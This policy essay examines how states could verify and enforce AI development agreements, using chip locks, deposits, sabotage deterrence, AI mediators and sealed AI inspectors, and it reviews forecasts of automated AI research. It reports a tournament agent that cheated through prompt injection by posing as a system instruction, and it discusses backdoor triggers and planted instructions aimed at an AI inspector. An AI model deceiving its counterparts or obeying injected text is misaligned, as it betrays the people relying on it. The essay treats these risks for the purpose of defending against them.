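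Treaty proposals already include chip-based controls, although the hardware is not ready. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on chip links, four include off-switches, three include offline licensing, and seven provide for on-site inspectors. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for built-in or retrofitted mechanisms that could disable chips remotely. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, it requires the parties to power the chips off and keep verifying, through inspectors or other approved methods, that they stay off.

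## Can technology bind a state to its promise?

A power meter or a signed log can show state A that state B has broken their agreement, but neither can stop B from breaking it. A commitment device might, because it makes breaking a promise impossible, slow or expensive. Examples are a chip that blocks forbidden work and a deposit that B forfeits if it cheats. Before relying on such a device, A has to know who can undo it, how fast and at what cost.

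### After detection

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and steps that go beyond restoring it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, calls the question Iklé posed in January 1961 the fundamental one about compliance.

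Governments have struggled to determine whether technology can bind a state to its promise. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, a White House memo whose subject line ended with "So What?", Clark (1983) sent President Reagan a senator's article on the implications of Soviet cheating.

With AI, A would restore its position by resuming the race, which helps only if A can still catch up. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), adds that penalizing a violation may be pointless if it has already caused a catastrophe.

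### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up a freedom. One of his examples is a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to an act that the kidnapper could use for blackmail, or commit one in front of him.

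Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), applied similar reasoning to states. He describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Fearon assumes both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly, so better information would not solve their problem.

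Suppose two states are dividing something valuable, and A's share is *x*. A would win a war with probability *p*f if it attacked first and *p*s if it attacked second. War costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize. Neither side attacks if

*p*f − *c*A < *x* < *p*s + *c*B

Suppose war would cost states A and B each 10 percent of what they are dividing. If A's chance of winning is 55 percent when it strikes first and 45 percent when it strikes second, any division that gives A between 45 and 55 percent keeps the peace. If those chances are instead 65 and 35 percent, A needs more than 55 percent to hold back, but B attacks unless A's share is below 45 percent. No division can then keep the peace, although both states would prefer many divisions to war.

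In an AI agreement, breaking out first corresponds to striking first. A commitment device can therefore help by reducing the advantage of cheating first, even if it cannot prevent cheating.

Fearon explains preventive war in a related way. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger might accept a promise of good treatment, but nothing would make the rival keep it after gaining strength, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. If AI shifts power quickly, a leading state's assurances that it will use AI peacefully have the same weakness.

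Fearon doubts that the extreme case, in which no settlement holds, is common. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had exaggerated ideas about the advantage of striking first, but even they did not reason that no settlement would hold. Fearon thinks such advantages more often raise the risk of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

### How much time a device has to buy

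Breakout time is how long B would need to reach the forbidden capability after it stopped complying. At the H100 speed and 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found, takes about 29 million chip-days. B would need about 290 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 29 days with a million.

A has to detect the breach, agree with its allies on what happened and act before B finishes. Suppose this takes 90 days. If B uses 100,000 chips, A has time to spare even without a device, but if B uses a million, a device has to delay B by about two months.

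The time a lock on the chips adds depends on how fast B can remove it. If B unlocks *r* chips a day and starts using each one immediately, it will have done *r* × *t*² / 2 chip-days of computing after *t* days. The table gives the results for a million locked chips.

| Chips B can free per day | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| All at once, through a software flaw or stolen key | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 34 days |
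| 10,000 | 76 days |
| 1,000 | 241 days |

To give A its 90 days, the lock would have to keep B from unlocking more than about 7,000 chips a day. A lock that takes a laboratory an hour to break on each chip could do that if B had fewer than about 300 laboratories. A lock that fails on every chip at once would not delay B. B could also unlock chips in secret before openly leaving the agreement, so A would still need inspections for tampering.

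### Licences that need a rival's signature

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement based on secure chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report, and states respond to violations by other means, probably including breaking the limits themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden work, and no state can rewrite the rules alone. Either kind could also include switches that let someone decide case by case whether a chip may run.

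The simplest such switch is a mutual veto. Each state's chips run only with a current licence signed by the other, so either state can shut down much of the other's AI computing by not renewing the licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to do this regularly, but they think the veto would give a state that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A veto covering only training runs that advance the frontier would be less drastic but harder to build.

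Whether the device binds B depends on how many signatures a licence needs. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But if B is one of them, it can license itself, and the device doesn't bind it. However the keys are shared out, the device binds B only if B and its friends hold too few keys to keep B's chips running, which means that the other states can shut those chips down.

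A could also abuse the veto by letting B's licences lapse and racing ahead. B would refuse to sign A's in return, but A's chips would keep running until their existing licences expired. If B's licences had a day left and A's had three months, A could complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP on a million chips in that time. To prevent this, both states' licences would have to expire at the same time.

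### Rules that change only by joint vote

In the basic ruleset-based design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every change to the rules. Each version expires after, say, three months, so chip owners must install the next one. Unanimity keeps the other states from turning the rules against B, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

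Expiry creates a problem when the states can't agree on a new version. If the chips lock when the current version expires, any state can threaten to shut them all down by refusing to sign a new one. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the states extend the current version instead. But if a single signature were enough, B could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority, two blocs out of three could threaten to withhold it and make demands of the third.

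One proposed fix is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so no state could secretly approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so they would not need to fear later restrictions. But the rules would have to start very strict, and nobody could force owners to install a fix for a security flaw.

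### Which kind of agreement would last longer?

Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *U*(W), and *P*(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both. *P*(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it defects, or breaks the agreement, first. Losing the race is worth zero, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

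*U*(W) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(W|D) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, though a 33 percent risk of catastrophe would raise it to about 75 percent.

With enough risk, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. By the inequality, that happens when *P*(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/*U*(W), or 33 percent if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*U*(W), which does not follow from their own formula.)

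They admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system that nobody controls. If losing the race were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 61 percent. The model also treats every violation as total, although a real state might refuse one inspection or run one small secret experiment.

Trust matters even below the threshold, because the test assumes that each side expects the other to comply. With the same starting values, a race at even odds is worth 0.675 to each side, which is worse than the agreement but better than complying while the rival defects. Suppose two sides, A and B, choose at the same time, and a side that defects alone has a 60 percent chance of winning. A should comply if it thinks B is at least 42 percent likely to comply. If a lone defector has a 70 percent chance of winning, A needs to think B is at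 least 83 percent likely to comply. An agreement could therefore pass Aarne and Petrie's test and still collapse if a rumour made one side doubt the other.

They conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than those based on a ruleset. If A quickly detects a violation by B, A can start racing at once, so B gains little by going first. Under a ruleset, B might spend years secretly learning to unlock its chips while A's stayed locked. B could then veto any change to the rules that still bound A.

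That conclusion depends on A being able to respond in time. A verification-based agreement leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie would favour a ruleset if a few hours of rule-breaking could give B a decisive advantage, but they don't currently find that plausible. A ruleset would also be safer if the lock on A's chips had an emergency release that B couldn't block, but a false alarm could then unlock everyone's chips at once.

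### Joint custody and chips held abroad

The parties could also share physical control, for instance by giving A's staff access to the switch that cuts power to B's data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose joint off-switches in a strategy paper on superintelligence.

On B's territory, though, B's police could remove A's staff within hours, and its electricians could bypass the switch soon afterwards. The arrangement would give A an unmistakable warning but would delay B very little, unless the chips also needed A's signature to run.

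Chips outside B's territory are harder for B to take back. B could place some in a neutral country, or the rivals could each host some of the other's. The owners could still use them remotely for permitted work. Suppose each side has a million H100-equivalents and places 300,000 of them with a neutral host. If B broke the agreement and the host gave B's share to A, B would need 41 days instead of 29 for a run of 10^27 FLOP, while A, with 1.3 million chips, would need 22.

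This arrangement both punishes B and improves A's position, which money alone cannot do. But the host could seize the chips for itself or hand them to the wrong side. Owners would also worry that the host might steal their models.

A more ambitious version would put all frontier AI development in one international project. Aarne and Petrie consider this a large political demand. The parties would still have to check that nobody was secretly running a rival project.

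### Automatic penalties

A penalty is more believable if the injured state doesn't have to decide whether to impose it. Before the agreement begins, B could place money with a neutral institution that would pay it to A if B were proven to have violated the agreement. Like the confession in Schelling's kidnapping story, the deposit gives B a reason to keep its word.

If B expected to gain $500 billion by cheating and had a 50 percent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter it. If B thought it could win lasting dominance over its rivals, probably no deposit would be large enough. A deposit could still deter smaller violations, such as refusing an inspection.

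Someone or something also has to decide whether B has cheated. An automatic trigger, such as a tamper alarm, would be fast but could take billions of dollars from B because of a broken sensor. A panel of judges would make fewer such mistakes but might still be hearing evidence when B finished its run.

Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), proposes a range of penalties with clearly specified triggers. States could stop exporting chips or chip-design tools to the violator, switch off its hardware remotely, impose tariffs or a full trade embargo, and in extreme cases threaten force. He would also reward compliance, for instance with early access to the commercial benefits of AI. Graded penalties let states respond to a small breach without ending the agreement. But cutting off new chips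 does little within a 29-day breakout, because B already has all the chips it needs.

### The threat of sabotage

Rivals might not need special devices if each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival use superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to gain lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

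*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It also suggests that this kind of standoff may arise by default.

Supporters of MAIM want states to make the standoff more predictable. Governments would discuss which projects they would not tolerate and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying the centres. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

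The most serious objection is that A may not see what B is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that owed much to better algorithms. A might start a conflict over a new cloud service that it mistook for a superintelligence project, or it might miss the real project, which would make its threat useless. As in the gunslingers' problem, each side may also fear that the other is about to attack.

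Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that MAIM has no clear red line comparable to a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the proposal lacks some of what deterrence needs. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because a state that stops loses the project anyway.

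Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without a precise red line. Even a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. They do name one activity that would justify sabotage, AI research that runs without human researchers. They add that, by most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so other states would have time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

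The reply on red lines is reasonable, but the threat still depends on A noticing the project in time. Verification would make mistakes less likely, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see deterrence as a path to verified agreements. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a "less explosive" version of MAIM, because A could stop B's chips without attacking anything. But if B broke the locks, A would probably have to fall back on sabotage or racing.

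The stakes may also be lower than supporters of MAIM assume. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let one country escape another's nuclear retaliation. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities has less reason to panic about falling behind, and its rival has less to gain by breaking an agreement. But Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, true or not.

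Mueller's later work offers an alternative to threatening sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. The proposal conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable.

### What a sovereign state can still do

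A government can leave an agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets members withdraw on three months' notice. In that time, a million unlocked H100s could complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. An AI agreement could keep B's chips locked during the notice period and afterwards, but that would give B a strong reason to attack the locks.

B could also make its own unrestricted chips. If it produced 50,000 H100-equivalents a month and used each batch immediately, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six months. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips and suggest that the parties could keep it that way. China is trying to build one, so this safeguard may not last.

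Finally, B can seize whatever is on its territory, including foreign-owned data centres and monitoring equipment. A can make the seized chips hard to use, but it can't get them back without force.

| Device | How B could undo it | How fast | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences that A must also sign | Break the chips' protection | At once through a shared flaw; months if each chip takes separate work | Delay |
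| Jointly approved rules | Same | Same | Delay, but A's chips may stay locked too |
| Joint off-switch in B's data centre | Expel A's staff and rewire the building | Hours or days | Almost no delay, but a clear warning to A |
| B's chips in another country | Persuade the host, or use force | Depends on the host | Binding for those chips while the host cooperates |
| Money held by a neutral institution | Accept the loss | Immediately | A cost, but no delay |
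| Threat of sabotage | Hide, fortify or spread out the project | Probably months or years | A deterrent if A sees the project in time |

Only the chips held abroad strictly bind B, and even then B depends on the host more than on the technology. The other devices delay B, warn A or make cheating more expensive. Limiting how many chips each side has may be the most reliable way to gain time. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents gives A about 290 days of warning without relying on a lock that B could break. But it would also take away most of the computing power B could have used for permitted work, and A would need to be confident that B had no hidden chips.

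## Can AI systems help states negotiate and inspect?

Before two states can enforce a limit on AI, they have to agree on its terms, including how many inspections it allows and what happens if one of them cheats. AI systems might help them find terms they can both accept. They might also read one side's secret records and tell the other side only whether the first is complying. So far, researchers have tested AI negotiators and mediators mostly in games, consumer disputes and discussions among strangers, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen between rival states.

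### Why good deals go unfound

An agreement with 20 clauses and three options for each has about 3.5 billion possible versions. A negotiator who compared one a second would need 110 years. Negotiators look at only a few versions, so they can easily miss a good trade. For example, if one state agreed to special rules for one military data centre, the other might accept many more inspections elsewhere, but perhaps nobody thinks to suggest it.

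Such trades are easier to find if both sides say what they care about most. But if A admits it would settle for 50 inspections a year, it probably won't get 100. Besides the commitment problem discussed earlier, James Fearon gave private information, and the incentive to misrepresent it, as a reason that states fail to settle. Bargaining also leaks information. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of a game in which players trade coloured chips, points out that every offer and refusal reveals part of what a player privately values.

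Secrecy can also make it hard for states to prove their claims. State A might know from an informant that state B has a hidden data centre, but showing B the evidence could get the informant killed. Or B might be innocent but able to prove it only by opening its research records. An AI system that both states trusted could examine the evidence and keep it secret.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group can support. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice count of those predictions picks the winner. The participants then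 criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks revised versions in the same way.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and their views were often closer together afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* attributes most of the success to the system's simulated vote. After a round of criticism, the system gave minority views more than proportional weight.

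This is very different from negotiating a treaty. Participants gave up nothing by supporting a statement, whereas a government gives something up when it signs an agreement. They also had little reason to lie about their opinions. The designers chose rankings partly because adding up how strongly people felt would let anyone gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings limit this, but a state could still misreport its ranking.

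### Tournaments between AI negotiators

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a tournament in which AI agents bargained over the price of a chair and the terms of a tenancy and a job. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for their agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The first report covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

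Agents instructed to be warm and sympathetic reached more deals, and so did better overall in the tenancy and job talks. But they got less from the deals they reached than colder agents did. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that counterparts routinely walked away from an agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics". The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation.

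Another strong agent, Inject+Voss, cheated by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers. It assured them that it would not see the answers, and many complied. This technique, called prompt injection, is a serious risk for any AI system that has to read material from a hostile state.

The tournament's organisers gave every agent its goals, but a government's goals are often in dispute at home. Each negotiation ended when the agents agreed or walked away, so the tournament didn't test whether an agreement would survive for years after the signing, as one between states has to. Because all the agents ran on the same model, it also can't show what happens when one side has a much better model than the other.

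The board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, is slightly closer to statecraft. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared AI messages with human ones in 1,000 negotiating phases from real games. All the models fell short on reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. This is discouraging for arms control, which largely involves reassuring a rival, though newer models may do better.

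### AI mediators and working diplomats

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in an argument over a refund for a basketball jersey. An AI system played the angry buyer, and 164 people played the seller.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58% |

Those differences could easily be chance. The AI mediator did calm the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by another AI model. It also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The human mediators were novices, and professionals would probably have done better. All the mediators could also see how both sides ranked the issues, and rival states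 would be reluctant to allow that.

Using AI only to prepare people for talks has had mixed results. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), preparation by an AI system raised people's trust and confidence about as much as preparation by human mediators, but the test had only 38 participants. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) compared two AI coaches with a plain handbook in a trial of 267 people. The handbook left people feeling more capable than either coach did, and they found it easier to use.

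Diplomats already use AI to help them negotiate. According to Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), Raphael Leuner of the German Foreign Office told a panel in Delhi that data labs in German ministries use AI to process documents and support negotiations. Climate negotiators have used it to draft questions and combine their views, and 91 percent of them reported insights they would otherwise have missed, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). That figure comes from their own feedback after the sessions and concerns preparation, not bargaining.

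In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin, said that negotiators can ask AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it better reflect Russia's position. According to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had earlier described conversations with the American model Grok. An envoy who types a negotiating position into a foreign company's model may be disclosing that position.

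The advice may also be poor. In June 2025 IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, asked six leading models for advice on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. The models averaged 27 out of 100 on professional standards such as due diligence and disclosing risks. Developers have since replaced those models, but there is little public testing of the newer ones. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 works and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft, seven of which used games such as Diplomacy. Governments may have run better tests in secret.

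Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on narrow tasks, such as flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft, with an official responsible for each decision. Such tests seem more useful to a foreign ministry than a score for diplomacy in general.

### What a confidential mediator can and cannot fix

Two states could each tell their limits to a sealed AI system that acts as a confidential mediator. The system would report only whether a deal acceptable to both exists. If there is none, neither state will have revealed its limits to the other.

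Each side can gain by lying to an AI mediator. Suppose state A is willing to give state B trade concessions worth up to $80 billion in return for a stricter limit on training. The minimum B would accept is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion, and B reports it honestly. If A's reported maximum is at least as high as B's minimum, the mediator sets the price halfway between them.

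| Maximum A reports | Chance of a deal | A's average gain if there is a deal | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion (the truth) | 80% | $20 billion | $16 billion |
| $60 billion | 60% | $35 billion | $21 billion |
| $53 billion | 53% | $40 billion | $21.3 billion |
| $40 billion | 40% | $50 billion | $20 billion |

A does best by claiming that it would pay only about $53 billion. It loses some deals that both sides would have liked, but gets a better price in the rest. B has the same reason to exaggerate the minimum it would accept.

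A better rule can't fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side knows only its own limit, and neither can be sure that the limits overlap, no rule can deliver every worthwhile deal. The proof assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and that no outsider adds money. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 billion, even the best possible rule produces a deal only when A's maximum is at least $25 billion above B's minimum. That rule misses 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gains.

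The negotiators would still have an incentive to lie if the mediator answered only yes or no and left the price to them. If A reports $53 billion and hears yes, it learns that B has said it would take $53 billion or less, and can bargain from there. If A could also keep trying new figures while B's stayed fixed, it could find B's reported limit to within $1 billion after seven answers, so the parties would have to restrict the number of attempts.

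The theorem's assumptions suggest some ways around it. A third country that badly wanted an agreement could add money. If both sides were sure that A would pay at least $60 billion and B would accept $40 billion, they could fix the price at $50 billion and neither would have a reason to lie. The mediator could also check each side's claims against that side's internal papers, but a government that expected this could write misleading papers. A government might not even have a settled limit on what it would pay or accept. In the jersey dispute, the sellers' priorities before and after the argument were only moderately correlated.

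The AI can search billions of packages and keep the failed ones secret. How well it searches depends on what the parties tell it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), AI agents traded in 30 simulated markets. A mediator with complete information about what each agent valued came close to the best possible result, but with little or only coarse information, it did worse than agents who talked directly to each other. The researchers supplied the information, so nobody could lie to the mediator. If two states distrusted an AI mediator enough to tell it very little, they might do better without it.

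Even an ideal mediator can't make the parties keep the deal, which is the commitment problem again.

### A model that reads the records and forgets them

An AI inspector would do a different job. It would read B's records and tell A whether B was complying:

1. A and B agree on a model, a question and a short list of permitted answers, such as "consistent with the agreement", "inconsistent" or "not enough records".
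2. Both sides watch as technicians load the model onto a sealed computer with no outside connection.
3. B loads the records, and the model can ask for more.
4. The model gives one of the permitted answers.
5. The two sides destroy the computer's memory together.

A model could read a sample of B's prompts and code and judge whether B was using inference on its permitted chips for forbidden AI research, a question that power meters and re-runs leave open. It could also examine A's intelligence about a hidden site without exposing the informant.

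Keeping the answer short is the main protection for B's secrets. A choice among three answers can carry at most about 1.6 bits of information, so 500 answers a year could leak about 800 bits. That would be enough for three encryption keys but far too little for a model's weights. Human inspectors remember what they read and can tell their governments, whereas both sides can watch an AI inspector's memory chip being shredded.

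To rely on the answer, both sides would first have to trust that:

- the model has no hidden loyalty to either of them
- the hardware runs that model and nothing else, and has no secret way to send data out
- B's records are genuine and complete
- the question is fair and does not fish for other secrets
- no copy of the records survives

The model is probably the hardest of these. A developer could secretly train it to favour one side, perhaps only when the records contain a particular phrase. If the phrase is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, so testers are very unlikely to find it by guessing. Publishing the weights would help, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out such a trigger. Each side could supply its own model, with human inspectors reviewing any case where the two disagreed. That would stop one biased model from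 deciding a case alone, but if each model always favoured its own side, the states would again have to rely on the inspectors.

B could also manipulate an honest model, because B writes the records. It could hide instructions in its code comments, as Inject+Voss hid them in a negotiation. Newer models may be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, but a state could put far more effort into the attack than one contestant did. Before relying on an inspector, A and B should each try to trick it with fake records that contain known violations.

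Keeping the records secret also has a drawback. If the inspector answers "inconsistent", it can't give its reasons without revealing what it read, so B can't rebut the finding and A has no evidence to show its allies. If the inspector gives 500 answers a year and wrongly reports a violation 1 percent of the time, B would face about five false accusations a year even if it complied perfectly. An answer of "inconsistent" should therefore lead to private talks or a visit by human inspectors, not to an automatic penalty.

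### Can a tool help people agree without persuading them?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants people to build tools for reasoning and coordination in time to help with that transition. These include negotiation assistance that finds deals good for everyone, and "privacy-preserving assurance tech" that lets people trust agreements nobody can enforce today. This approach applies differential technology development to AI itself, by aiming to have AI that helps people coordinate before more advanced systems make coordination urgent.

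The market will supply some of this negotiation technology. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. But no company has a similar reason to build a mediator that two rival governments would trust, so public or charitable money would probably make more difference there. Governments may also be able to test such a mediator on low-stakes work. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and an AI mediator could help draft them.

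One objection is that a system good at finding agreement is also good at persuading, because both skills depend on predicting what people will accept. Some of the 2026 evidence supports this. The AI system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* was substantially better than human mediators at inferring what users thought and felt. Therapist 2.0, one of the more successful agents in the negotiation tournament, was instructed to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated trade talks, warns that methods for better persuasion and bargaining could be misused in diplomacy.

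These experiments don't show that an AI system could talk a government into a bad treaty. Governments have lawyers, rival ministries and often months to read a draft, while the people in the experiments mostly had a few minutes. The risk is greater for a leader or envoy who consults a chatbot alone. An AI mediator trained to win approval may also learn to write vague clauses, which both sides accept because each reads them differently. Negotiators could guard against this by having each side write down, before signing, what a clause would permit in a dozen specific cases.

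The parties could also limit what the mediator can say. If it can only propose packages of terms from an agreed list, it cannot flatter or argue, and each side can have its own experts and AI systems examine the proposal. The parties would lose the calming messages that seemed to help in the jersey dispute, but human diplomats can provide those.

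## Can the tools be ready in time?

The AI company employees who asked for these tools in July 2026 worried most about automated AI research. A rough deadline is therefore the date when AI systems can do most of that research themselves, because capabilities could then improve faster than governments can negotiate. Forecasts of that date published in 2026 range from 2027 to the early 2030s. The tools need anywhere from a few months to about eight years to be ready.

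### When AI might do its own research

IFP reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have made statements that point to full automation of AI research by 2028. The leaders know more about their systems than outsiders do, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

One of the slower forecasts comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks in almost no time. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks and get through them 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles their speed, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. Overall progress speeds up less than this, because experiments also need chips.

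Kwa guessed that AI was already doing 25 to 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026, and his median date for passing 99 percent is 2032. He deliberately made several conservative assumptions, such as that AI never automates everything. But he spent only about 15 hours on the project and describes the inputs as educated guesses.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automation much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In November they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

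The group's forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, a lesser milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. A research programme built around any one of these dates would have needed a new plan within months.

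### Has progress already sped up?

A study of Anthropic influenced the November forecast most. Between August and October, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4 percent.

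However, Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

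Anthropic's own figures show heavy use of AI but don't settle how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that in September the company said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that none of the work was rated fully autonomous.

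The outside evidence is mixed. According to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November. But when Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for employees. AI may be improving fastest at work that a computer can check, but a lot of research work can't be checked that way.

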